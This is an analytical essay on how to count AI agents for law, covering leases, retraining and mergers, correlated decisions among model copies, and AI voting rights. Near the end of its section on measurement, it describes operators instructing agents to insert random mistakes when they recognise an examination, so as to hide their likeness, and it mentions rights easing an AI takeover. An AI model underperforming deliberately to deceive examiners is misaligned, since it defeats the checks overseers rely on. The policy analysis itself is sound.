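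The tenant could also be the group. If all eleven agents work for one storage business, the fuel delivery was the group's breach and the whole $110,000 is available to pay for it. Ordinary partnerships are similar in that each general partner is liable for the firm's debts. This fits the version of the twins in which each is happy if the other succeeds. But membership would be hard to establish. The operator might say that the copy at fault had moved to a different project the day before, or that an agent hired from another company had the idea for the delivery. A group that wanted to count as five could claim to have five separate goals, and a court would have little way to check.

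The last candidate is a company that the agents run. The company signs the lease, and copying the agents changes only the size of its workforce. Alexander and colleagues accept that this avoids the puzzles, because the legal person is not strictly identical to any AI system and can stay the same while the systems change. The scholarly proposal for an A-corp, a human-owned company that acts only through a digital certificate, uses the same advantage. A court would still need to decide which copies had authority to act for the company, as courts routinely do with human employees.

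Alexander and colleagues have two doubts about the company as a solution. They see little gain for present systems, since AI developers are already legal persons and can set up subsidiaries. For a future system with morally important interests, they think a company would protect the wrong thing. They compare it to responding to slavery by creating corporations with controlling interests in slaves. This second doubt is convincing for protections but much less so for leases, because a landlord needs a tenant who can pay the rent, whether or not that tenant has a mind.

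### Retraining, merging and inflated numbers

A lease may last longer than the model that signed it, because developers often retrain models and can also merge two, for example by averaging their weights. Alexander and colleagues ask whether a retrained model remains the same legal person and whose obligations survive a merger. The answers differ depending on whether the model, the running copy or a company holds the status.

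| Holder | After retraining | After a merger | How someone could inflate the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new person, unless the law allows some change | A third person, while the first two may still exist | Make slightly altered versions |
| Instance | Ends for Beckmann and Butlin; the thread continues for Chalmers | Two histories end up in one conversation | Start more conversations |
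| Persistent agent | The same, if it keeps its memory and accounts | One agent holds both sets of notes and debts | Divide the memory and open more accounts |
| Group | The same, unless its goals change | Members and debts are pooled | Claim separate goals |
| Company | The same | The surviving company takes on both sets of debts | Register more companies |

If the status belongs to the weights, making identical copies adds no holders, so this choice would appeal to anyone worried about copies multiplying votes. But changing one number among billions produces a different set of weights with almost exactly the same behaviour, and a computer could make a million such variants. Lawmakers would need to decide how much the weights can change before they count as a new holder.

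*This Is So Claude!* describes a possible standard under which an AI system remains the same as long as people can trust it for the same things, to the same degree, in the same contexts. This would suit a landlord, who cares about conduct rather than model weights, but it causes a problem when a system is retrained because of its conduct. Suppose a court ordered the operator to retrain the agents so that they never stored fuel again. If the retraining worked, people could trust the agents in a way they couldn't before, so the old tenant would no longer exist and nobody would be left to pay the $60,000. Debts therefore have to survive retraining, even if the law treats the retrained system as new for some other purpose.

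Company mergers are easier to handle because the old companies normally disappear and the survivor inherits their debts. Merging two models leaves the original files intact, so the operator can run all three models. A rule copied from company law would have to specify whether the merged model shares the old debts, takes them over or starts with none. The last option would give every debtor an easy way to avoid its debts.

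### When copies count separately

Two complete copies start to differ almost as soon as they run, but it is hard to say when this makes them two agents.

One answer in *How to Count AIs* comes from John Locke. On his approach, mental states belong to the same thinker if they are disposed to interact with one another, and with no others, in the way mental states normally do. For example, a person's belief and desire can combine to produce an action. By this test, the eleven agents become separate thinkers as soon as they are copied, even though their contents are still identical, because what one learns no longer affects the rest. A shared folder of notes would reconnect them to some extent.

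The test of goals can give the same answer or the opposite one. Some goals refer to whoever holds them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. Two copies that each want to be the one who helps a customer could be rivals from the start, despite having identical instructions. But if both want the warehouse to make money, by whatever means, they might stay on the same side for years while their memories drifted far apart. How alike two copies are is therefore a poor measure of how separate they are. Likeness helps predict whether they will make the same mistake, but it helps much less in deciding which of them to punish.

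The law holds a woman of sixty responsible for what she did at twenty, though she may have little in common with her younger self. Two related AI instances could be much more alike than that, so Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that they may share rights and responsibilities, for example in intellectual property or reputation.

The comparison works well for what happened before the copying. Each of the eleven agents is a continuation of the one that signed, as the older woman is of the younger, so each could fairly inherit the promise. It works less well afterwards, because the other ten agents are more like siblings of the copy that stored the fuel than later stages of it, and they may have had no way to stop it. On this reasoning, all eleven would owe the landlord for the broken lease, because the promise was made before the split.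 But if the same copy later drove a forklift into a visitor, only that copy would be responsible, unless the agents were working as a group.

The law may need to count AI systems differently for protections than for debts. Bostrom and Shulman think that if a program is conscious, running it twice produces twice as much experience, even if the two runs are exactly alike. A law against cruelty to such systems would then have to protect each run, including runs that share a bank account and debts.

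Whatever the theory, officials would probably need a fixed event, such as registration or the opening of a separate account, to mark when a copy becomes a separate holder. The choice of event would be somewhat arbitrary, as a voting age is. Alexander and colleagues note that the drafters of the 1951 Refugee Convention disagreed profoundly about what makes someone a refugee, but the definition they agreed on has been in use for about 75 years.

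Unlike refugees, however, copies can be designed to fit almost any definition. If separate status brought an extra vote or a new trading limit, the operator would give each copy a few different memories and call it independent. It might also describe the copies as one agent when they needed to share a licence, and as eleven when the landlord sought payment. To prevent this, the law would have to define what counts as one agent before a dispute began, and apply that definition to an agent's debts as well as its rights.

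## Measuring how many copies there are and how alike they act

Even if a law defined what counts as one agent, the number of agents would reveal little about how many independent choices they were making. Counts also vary widely, as they do for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop, and humans could post while posing as agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that the number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000, then fell to less than a tenth of that. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) analysed a sample of 68,228 posts, when the site had 2.45 million registered agents. Removing spam, which made up 58% of the sample, left 4,217 agents.

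If a state had granted legal status on registration, at least 1.5 million agents would have gained it, but a court would have found at most 17,000 people to hold responsible. Neither figure measures how many different decisions the agents would make, since thousands of them could be running on one model.

### The effective number

The effective number is the number of independent agents that would give the same spread of outcomes as a group of correlated ones. Suppose n agents each make a decision on many occasions, which an observer writes down as 1 for selling and 0 for holding. Each agent's decisions have the same variance, σ², and each pair of agents has a correlation of r. The variance of the group's average is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) shared terms of size rσ², divided by n²:

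variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent agents has variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The statistician Leslie Kish published this correction in 1965 for surveys whose respondents resemble one another. m equals n when r is 0, but approaches 1/r as the group grows when r is above 0. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about yes-or-no decisions. If each agent is right with probability p, the variance of the group's average never falls below p(1 − p)r.

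For 10,000 agents with r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 9,999 × 0.3, or about 3,001, so the effective number is about 3.3. With r = 0.05, the effective number is about 20.

| Agents | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Very small correlations matter in large groups. If any two agents' decisions have a correlation of 0.001, a group of 10,000 behaves like about 900 independent agents. But someone comparing only two of the agents would need millions of decisions to distinguish that correlation from zero.

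The formula assumes that all the agents have the same variance and count equally. The pairs don't have to be equally correlated, because the average correlation gives the same answer, but the average doesn't show whether the agents form blocs. Two equal blocs that always took opposite sides would cancel out, and the formula would give an infinite number of independent agents.

The effective number also describes only how much an average varies, so it doesn't show how likely an extreme is. Suppose 10,000 trading agents each sell on 1% of days, with r = 0.3. They might all follow a single shared signal on 30% of days and decide separately on the rest, in which case all 10,000 would sell together on about three days in a thousand. Or some news might make them all somewhat more likely to sell, and a complete sell-off could then be far rarer. The effective number is 3.3 in both cases, so a regulator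 worried about crashes would need to know more than r.

Copies' answers can be correlated even though the software picks each copy's tokens separately. For any single prompt, the runs are independent, but every copy has the same probability of giving a particular answer, and that probability changes from prompt to prompt. If a model always answers the same half of a set of questions correctly and the other half incorrectly, two copies' results have a correlation of 1 across the set, even though the copies never communicate.

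### Counting models, owners and activity

Measuring r requires records of many decisions, which are often unavailable. A simpler measure is how concentrated the agents are on a few models. Competition authorities measure market concentration by squaring each firm's share and summing the squares, and the same index works for models. If 60% of agents run on one model, 30% on another and 10% on a third, the index H is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. This is also the chance that two agents picked at random share a model. The inverse, 1/H, is about 2.2, so the agents are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 2.2 models.

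On its own, this index wrongly treats copies of one model as identical and different models as unrelated. Combining it with correlations corrects both errors. In a large group, the average correlation is H times the correlation between agents on the same model, plus (1 − H) times the correlation between agents on different models. If those correlations were 0.6 and 0.3, the group above would have an average correlation of about 0.44 and an effective number of about 2.3. Spreading the agents evenly over a hundred models would raise the effective number only to 3.3, because agents on different models would still be correlated.

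Common control, where one person or company directs several legally separate entities, must be counted separately. An official would link all entities that share an owner, a payer or a source of instructions, and count each linked group as one. *How to Count AIs* cites, as a parallel, a US law that requires certain businesses to report their real owners. Averages can mislead here too. Moltbook's figure of 88 agents per owner would be the same whether every owner had 88 or one owner had nearly all of them. The number of linked groups also differs from the number of models in use, because a thousand unrelated people may use the same model and a single firm may run ten models under one strategy.

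The last measure is the share of an activity, such as court filings, trades or public comments, that comes from one model. It weights agents by how much they do, so one that files 5,000 complaints counts 5,000 times as much as one that files a single complaint. It is the most useful of these measures for a court or agency worried about being overwhelmed, but also the hardest to obtain.

| Measure | Data needed | Who holds the data |
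|---|---|---|
| Effective number | Many agents' decisions on the same occasions | Operators, and the exchanges or agencies that receive the decisions |
| Concentration over models | The model behind each agent | Operators; model providers, for agents on their own servers |
| Common control | Owners, payers and sources of instructions | Company registries, banks, platforms and cloud providers |
| Share of an activity | The model behind each filing, trade or comment | Nobody in full: the recipient has the document, and the provider may have the request that produced it |

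When people download a model's weights and run them on their own machines, no provider has a record of the requests.

### Copies with the same instructions

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts their finding that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

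*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of copies with people. The researchers gave 16 models and 301 people twelve open requests, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner, and some had to differ from one. The models answered each request 50 times under each condition, with no shared memory.

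| How often two answers agreed | No goal | Goal: match | Goal: differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Agreement rates are not correlations, because some answers match by chance, but the human figures provide a baseline. Like people, the copies adjusted to the goal, but they were much worse than people at differing. Results varied greatly by model. When told to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, and copies of DeepSeek-R1 only 11%. When the researchers had each model list a hundred answers and then pick one at random, agreement between copies averaged 12%, so the models could produce varied answers but mostly didn't. Telling the copies that their partner was identical made little difference on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and those that reason step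 by step did better at differing, so newer models may do better still.

Similarity in longer texts is harder to interpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times, then scored how close the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

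But answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of answers to the same request typically scored about 0.7 for similarity even when they expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this resemblance explains only part of the effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have also favoured that comparison since ancient times, and neither study had a human comparison group.

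Wording may become more alike even when the decisions behind it do not. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that the text of code submitted to programming contests had become more alike since AI assistants spread, but found no sign that contestants' approaches had. The study looked at people using AI tools, not autonomous agents, but it gives reason not to infer correlated decisions from similar prose.

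*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested how alike copies of a model act when making decisions. Four agents, each a separate call to the same model, decided whether to take part in an activity without communicating. The group lost more the further its turnout was from one third. Each prompt included a long random code. When every agent had its own code, groups running on GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved almost as if the agents were independent. When all four shared one code, 91% of the GPT groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices.

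The agents behaved as if they read the code as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. With a shared code, the losses were 3.5 to 3.8 times those of independent agents, which makes the four agents equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. In another version, each agent had its own code, but every code began with the time it was created, a common format in databases. All of these codes counted as low numbers, and more than 90% of the agents took part. When agents with a shared code were also told to choose at random and independently, unanimity fell to 61% and 69%, still well above the 18% and 40% expected by chance.

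The same weights and nearly the same instructions produced correlations close to zero or close to one, depending on an input detail that a human would probably have ignored. So a correlation measured in one deployment may not hold after someone changes a database's format.

### Copies with different instructions

Operators often give copies different jobs and personalities, and the evidence on how much this changes the way they act looks contradictory. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different intensities of ADHD traits. The assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in the traits they expressed, and the choice of model for at most 2.6%. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 36% of the variation in originality to the prompt.

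Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found much less separation. They wrote 1,144 personas, each drawn from 26 attributes such as age, country and political ideology, and had eight models answer questionnaires in character. They measured the range of answers with the same inverse of squared shares as above. On a personality test with five options per question, people used the equivalent of 3.69 options, and all but one of the models used between 1.36 and 3.58. Adding personas did not fill the gaps in the range of answers. On moral questions, the assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the differences between answers.

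These results are compatible if instructions separate copies mainly on the points they directly address. A persona defined by a trait will express that trait, but a persona defined by age and politics may still give the model's usual answer to a moral dilemma. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, personas based on the human participants made copies more like people, but still much worse than people at giving different answers. Two copies instructed to argue opposite sides of a lawsuit would do so, but might both overlook the same clause in the contract. Correlation therefore has to be measured on the decision that matters.

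### Different models

Using different models reduces likeness but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) focused on mistakes, because two good models will naturally agree on correct answers. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Across 349 models and another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture were more alike. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so improving accuracy alone is unlikely to make models less alike.

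That measure covers only questions both models get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. The result also reflects how often the models fail together, so two models that each make many errors, but never on the same question, score zero.

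Shared errors limit how much voting among models can improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classifying software had a correlation of about 0.52, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. Some of that correlation comes from models agreeing on correct answers, so it overstates how often they fail together.

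Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would have left out about 0.3%. Part of the gap is legitimate, because some applicants are a poor fit for the job and the models should agree about them.

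Shared training data is one likely cause of this likeness. Another is post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a review of earlier research, post-training is the cause of narrower output that studies have identified most consistently. Research surveyed in *Monoculture Robust Learning* shows that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, but ordinary training rarely produces such variety unless developers aim for it.

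### Agents that influence one another

Agents that exchange messages can become more alike than their weights alone would make them. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice. On mathematical word problems, 30 copies that saw one another's answers had an effective number of about 1.8, compared with about 6 when each copy saw only its own earlier answers. On difficult multiple-choice questions, agreement was 0.97 before any discussion, and the effective number with discussion was about 1.2.

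These figures include agreement on correct answers, so an effective number near 1 can mean that all the copies were right. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether copies were right or wrong together, and again found a ceiling that extra copies did not raise. Mixing three model families raised the ceiling from about 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports values between 1.2 and 1.5 on a similar measure across its set-ups, and accuracy was highest where that measure was highest.

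Agents may also influence each other without anyone planning it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), nobody told the agents that other agents existed. They had access to a data store, described as for their own convenience, and they read results that their partners had left there. Agents from one model family saved their half of the work in 48 of 50 trials without being asked. Even two models from the same provider differed in how often they did this. Counting owners would miss this kind of link, because two agents with different owners could share a store.

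### When likeness helps

Uniformity also has advantages. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that if every employer used one hiring algorithm, discrimination might be easier to find and remove, because outcomes would follow from a single ranking. They also reject the common objection that such an algorithm would shut more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. This makes Kim and colleagues' figure for applicants without interviews less significant, but it doesn't help an applicant whom every firm rejects for the same mistaken reason.

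Suppose any new model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. If a thousand firms use a thousand different models, about ten firms will have a faulty one. If they all use the same model, there is a 99% chance that no firm is affected and a 1% chance that all of them are. The expected number is ten in both cases. But firms that share a model could pool their testing budgets to examine it far more closely. If this reduced the risk to 0.1%, the expected number of affected firms would fall to one.

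That is a gain where harms simply add up. The trade is less favourable where a thousand simultaneous failures do far more than a thousand times the damage of one, and an insurer that must survive its worst year might prefer ten failures every year to a thousand at once. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge two further drawbacks. A single algorithm loses the benefit of averaging different judgments, and it tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates over unfamiliar ones who might turn out better. They doubt that it would be practical for everyone to use one system that combined many algorithms, though this is possible in theory. The 15-model vote on Colombian law suggests that combining models also helps little when their errors coincide.

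Copies are easy to predict only for someone who knows what they are responding to. Ezaki and colleagues told agents to send about 1% of customer requests, chosen at random, to a human reviewer. GPT-6 Sol selected 17 of 1,008 requests, close to the target, but all 17 were among the 18 requests whose codes fell in the lowest 1% of the range. An auditor who knew this rule could predict the choices of every copy, but a fraudster who knew it and could choose the codes could always avoid review. Once found, the fault was easy to correct. When the prompt supplied a random number, the four models tested followed it in 383 of 384 cases.

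Results from testing one copy apply to the others only if they run under the same conditions. In the turnout experiment, relabelling the shared code as belonging to a record instead of an agent cut GPT-6 Sol's unanimity from about 90% to 59%. Correcting the copies requires reaching all of them. A provider can update all the instances on its own servers in a day, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

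### What nobody counts, and how to evade a count

There appear to be no official statistics on how many agents are running, which models they use or who controls them. The Moltbook figures became public because Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. Even that database did not show which accounts were AI systems. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli saying that the platform had no way to check whether an agent was an AI or "just a human with a script".

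A legal duty to register agents would supply some of the missing data, but operators would have reasons to distort it. An operator could avoid a limit on concentration by registering slightly altered weights as a new model, accessing the same model through several resellers, or paying people to pose as owners and hide common control.

Checks on the wording of filings or comments would be easy to defeat. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling models to write as a poet with startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how varied their answers were. The number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. An operator could use a similar instruction to make a thousand comments look unrelated even though they all made the same argument.

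Errors are harder to disguise, so an examiner could give supposedly independent agents the same unfamiliar questions and check whether their wrong answers match more often than chance would predict. Slightly altering a copy's weights would probably not hide the similarity. Kim and colleagues found that when a Llama model adapted to handle images and a closely related text-only version were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. An operator could respond by instructing agents to add random mistakes whenever they recognised an examination. The examiner would then have to hide the questions among ordinary work, where deliberate mistakes would cost the operator money.

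## Votes, speech and petitions

Similarity between copies would matter most in an election, which adds up many choices and gives the whole result to the larger side. In their outline on digital minds, whose propositions are all tentative, Bostrom and Shulman write that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Equal votes are fair when nobody can manufacture voters, but if a party can, the result depends on its budget.

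A party could get loyal AI voters without knowing how to design them, by questioning a thousand different systems and copying the one whose answers it liked. Szentgáli-Tóth expects that robot voting rights would lead parties to compete to build more robots. Stone, in *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, imagines an AI candidate that wins although every eligible human votes against it. Other AI systems might multiply to stop it, but humans would be an irrelevant minority either way.

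### How large a bloc has to be

Suppose a million people vote in a two-way election, each deciding independently by tossing a fair coin. If a vote counts as +1 for one side and −1 for the other, it has a variance of 1. The margin is the sum of the votes, so it has a variance of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000 votes. It falls within 3,000 votes of zero in about 99.7% of such elections.

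If a million humans each vote by coin toss and 3,000 copies of one AI system all vote the same way, the copies determine the winner whenever the margin among the humans is below 3,000. This happens in about 99.7% of elections, though the copies are only about 0.3% of the electorate. One extra human would decide the result only when the others tied, about once in 1,250 elections. The copies' power comes entirely from voting together. If each tossed its own coin, the standard deviation of the margin would rise only from 1,000 to about 1,001.5.

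Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model of voting on American and European elections and rejected it. The model predicts that margins, as a percentage of the vote, shrink with the square root of the number of voters (an exponent of −0.5). In US presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. Large electorates are not much closer to an even split than small ones, because a recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction. When the researchers removed national swings from the data and shuffled congressional districts at random between states, the square-root pattern returned almost exactly.

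Human votes are therefore correlated too, which makes small blocs much weaker. Gelman and colleagues describe a forecasting model with state-level errors of about 3.5 percentage points. If each side's share of a million votes varies by that much around 50%, the margin has a standard deviation of 70,000 votes.

| Voters acting together | Chance of deciding, coin-toss model | Chance of deciding, with swings of 3.5 points |
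|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 99.7% | 3.4% |
| 70,000 | Practically 100% | 68% |
| 210,000 | Practically 100% | 99.7% |

The striking figure for 3,000 copies does not hold up, but a larger bloc would still be dangerous. With 210,000 copies, an operator would control almost every close contest and could overturn some that were not close. If humans were expected to favour the other side by 55% to 45%, with the same swings, the copies would still win about 94% of the time.

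With realistic swings, a bloc also has to grow in proportion to the electorate. Among 100 million voters, matching the last row would take 21 million copies, while the coin-toss model would require only 30,000. This requirement protects very well against a human faction, which has to recruit its members. An operator would instead pay for computing, and perhaps not much, since each copy would need to run only for the minutes it took to vote.

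Even if a million copies split 60% to 40%, they would add a net 200,000 votes to one side. Giving them different personalities might not remove this lean. Xiao and colleagues found that models assigned different political ideologies still gave much the same answers to moral questions. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (2013) quotes Gelman's observation that joining a coalition generally benefits those inside it and hurts those outside. Copies might form a coalition from the start, without the bargaining that human coalitions need to stay together.

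### Towns where companies vote

In a few Delaware towns, non-human entities already vote for mayors and councils. In 2008, the state legislature amended the charter of Fenwick Island, a beach town of about 400 residents, to let companies, partnerships and trusts that own property there vote. WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’* reports that 214 entities had registered, 12% of all voters. According to Spotlight Delaware, they cast 109 votes in the 2024 election, nearly a quarter of the total, and the last winning candidate finished only 55 votes ahead of the loser. Most of these entities are family trusts, so they can't be assumed to have voted as a bloc, but a bloc of a hundred would be enough to decide an election of this size.

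Critics of AI voting fear that one party could cast many votes, as happened in Newark, Delaware. One landowner there voted 31 times through companies each set up for a single property, according to Bloomberg Government's *Science Fiction Come to Life?* (2026), and the city then repealed entity voting. Fenwick Island avoids this by allowing each human one vote, whether as a resident or on behalf of an entity. A bill for Seaford would have required a notarised power of attorney and a check of names across the register, the Cape Gazette reported.

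Spotlight Delaware points out that Fenwick Island's charter sets no minimum share of a property and no limit on how many entities can own one. Ten friends could therefore still form ten companies, buy a beach house together and cast ten votes. They would need ten humans to cast those votes, though, which is why the cap works. An AI agent could run a thousand companies without gaining a thousand votes, as long as each company needed a different human to vote for it. But if the law let an AI agent hold the power of attorney, a new copy could sign for every company.

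The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Delaware argued that these votes dilute human votes, but the Delaware Superior Court dismissed the claim in May 2026. The court wrote that legal personhood depends "solely on legal recognition" and gave a humanoid robot as an example of something that is not a person, according to Common Dreams' *'Logical Conclusion' of Citizens United as Delaware Judge Lets Corporations Vote* (2026). On that reasoning, a legislature could make such a robot a legal person by statute. The ruling is a weaker precedent than the headlines suggested, because its grounds included lack of standing and lack of jurisdiction, according to Straight Arrow News' *Delaware has 2.1M corporations*. The state's Supreme Court paused the ACLU's appeal in November (Bouthier, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting*).

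### Remedies and ways around them

A state could deny AI systems the vote. The number of copies would then have no direct effect on elections, and an operator could get around the rule only by influencing humans or by using companies that can vote, like those in Delaware. AI systems could still have other rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans for harm, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The vote is an obvious example of such a right.

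A related proposal, *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025), would give every citizen an AI delegate that reads each bill and votes according to its owner's preferences. Because AI votes would be tied to the number of citizens, nobody could gain votes by copying a delegate. But the delegates might still make the same mistakes. Suppose a million of them run on one model, and 2% misread their owners and vote yes instead of no. The margin would move by 40,000 votes. If the same number of errors fell at random in both directions, they would typically move it by about 280.

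Other remedies let AI systems vote but stop copying from adding votes. *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong forum discussion, considers several of these for "ems", software emulations of individual human minds. Under one proposal, a person who makes a copy divides their vote with it, so the total never changes. The copies could each cast a fraction or decide together how to cast the single vote. The difference matters when they disagree. If ten copies split six to four, fractional voting gives the larger side a net fifth of a vote, but a majority decision among the copies gives it the whole vote.

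Both versions work better for ems than for AI models. An em descends from a human who was born once and already had a vote. An AI model has no such starting point, so an official would have to grant the first vote, and a developer could apply for another for each slightly altered model. Officials would then have to count originals, which is no easier than counting copies.

Splitting one vote among copies also gives people a reason to copy their opponents. Suppose a thief copies an AI voter 999 times and retrains the copies to support the other party. The victim keeps a thousandth of its vote, and the thief controls the rest. A state could count only copies made with the original's consent, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that developers may be able to engineer consent. Copies made without fraud could also object that a hundred of them would still share one vote after thirty years of separate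 lives.

One answer to that complaint is to give each copy its own vote after a waiting period, as children get theirs at eighteen. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* objected that designers could build ems that never diverge from the original. The delay would still stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging afterwards. For AI systems, the waiting period would have to count only time spent running, because otherwise anyone could store a million copies for eighteen years at very little cost. Requiring copies to differ by some percentage would be even easier to evade. If the state specified how they must differ politically, it would be choosing the votes itself.

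A fixed quota would protect humans from being outnumbered. For example, AI systems might elect 5 members of a 100-seat parliament, however many systems there were. Copying would then matter only within the quota, where the operator with the most copies could win all five seats. Those seats could still be decisive, because if the other 95 members split 48 to 47, the AI members would choose the winner. Gelman and colleagues show with an example that a share of votes is a poor measure of power. In a council whose four members have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, the member with 2 can never change a result, and the other three are equally powerful. A separate AI chamber that could delay laws but not pass them would be safer for humans, but of limited use to AI systems that needed a law passed for their protection.

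The remaining option, limiting copying itself, is the only one that deals with the cause, but it requires the most enforcement. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest an AI inspector that examines a machine, reports any crime and then forgets everything else. *Ideas wanted* is less optimistic. One contributor argued that because copies would be valuable workers, strict licensing would produce either a huge disenfranchised majority or an illegal underworld that the state had to suppress. Licensing only the copies that vote would avoid much of this, because a firm could still run as many workers as it liked, but it would create two classes of otherwise identical minds.

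| Remedy | Easiest way around it | Main complaint about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No vote for AI | Influence humans, or use companies that can vote | Excludes minds that may be like ours |
| One delegate per citizen | Influence the model that the delegates share | The AI has no say of its own |
| One vote shared by all copies | Register altered versions as new originals | Copies with different lives must agree |
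| Fractional votes | The same, or copy and retrain an opponent | A copy's vote shrinks when others are made |
| Fixed quota or separate chamber | Win the AI seats by making the most copies | The quota stays the same as the AI population grows |
| Limits on copying | Copy secretly or abroad | Restricts reproduction and requires surveillance |

Denying the vote to present AI systems is clearly the best of these options. It does little harm if they have no interests of their own, and officials can enforce it without knowing how many copies exist or what counts as an original. It would become unjust, however, if AI systems came to have minds like those of human citizens.

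### The equality objection

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes this case through Emma, an imagined AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. Emma lives under laws and economic rules she can't influence. She can't vote or own property, and her developer won't let her form political views in case they annoy customers. If adults deserve a vote because they live under the law, Emma seems to deserve one too.

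Two principles in Bostrom and Shulman's outline make the objection more precise. Both concern beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. The principle of substrate non-discrimination holds that two such beings have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of, which rules out ranking Emma below a human because she runs on chips. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination holds that the same is true if they differ only in how they came into existence, which rules out ranking the millionth copy of Emma below the first because it came from a file.

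Both principles apply only to beings that already match in function and experience, so neither implies that any existing AI system has a human being's moral status. They also don't imply that equal status brings an equal vote. Bostrom and Shulman state that two beings with the same status may deserve different treatment for practical reasons. In their example, copies made through illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power that similar minds with a different origin would not. The limits would reduce the incentive to make such copies, and the damage if someone made them anyway.

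This exception is sensible but narrow. It applies only where the law already restricts replication, so it can't replace such a law, and it doesn't cover an operator who makes a million copies legally. It also burdens the copy for something its maker did. Many countries once denied inheritance to children born outside marriage, partly to discourage the parents, and most have since abandoned the practice as unfair to the children. Bostrom and Shulman could answer that one such child could not outvote a country, while a large number of copies could. But that answer depends on the number of copies, so it would apply equally to copies made legally.

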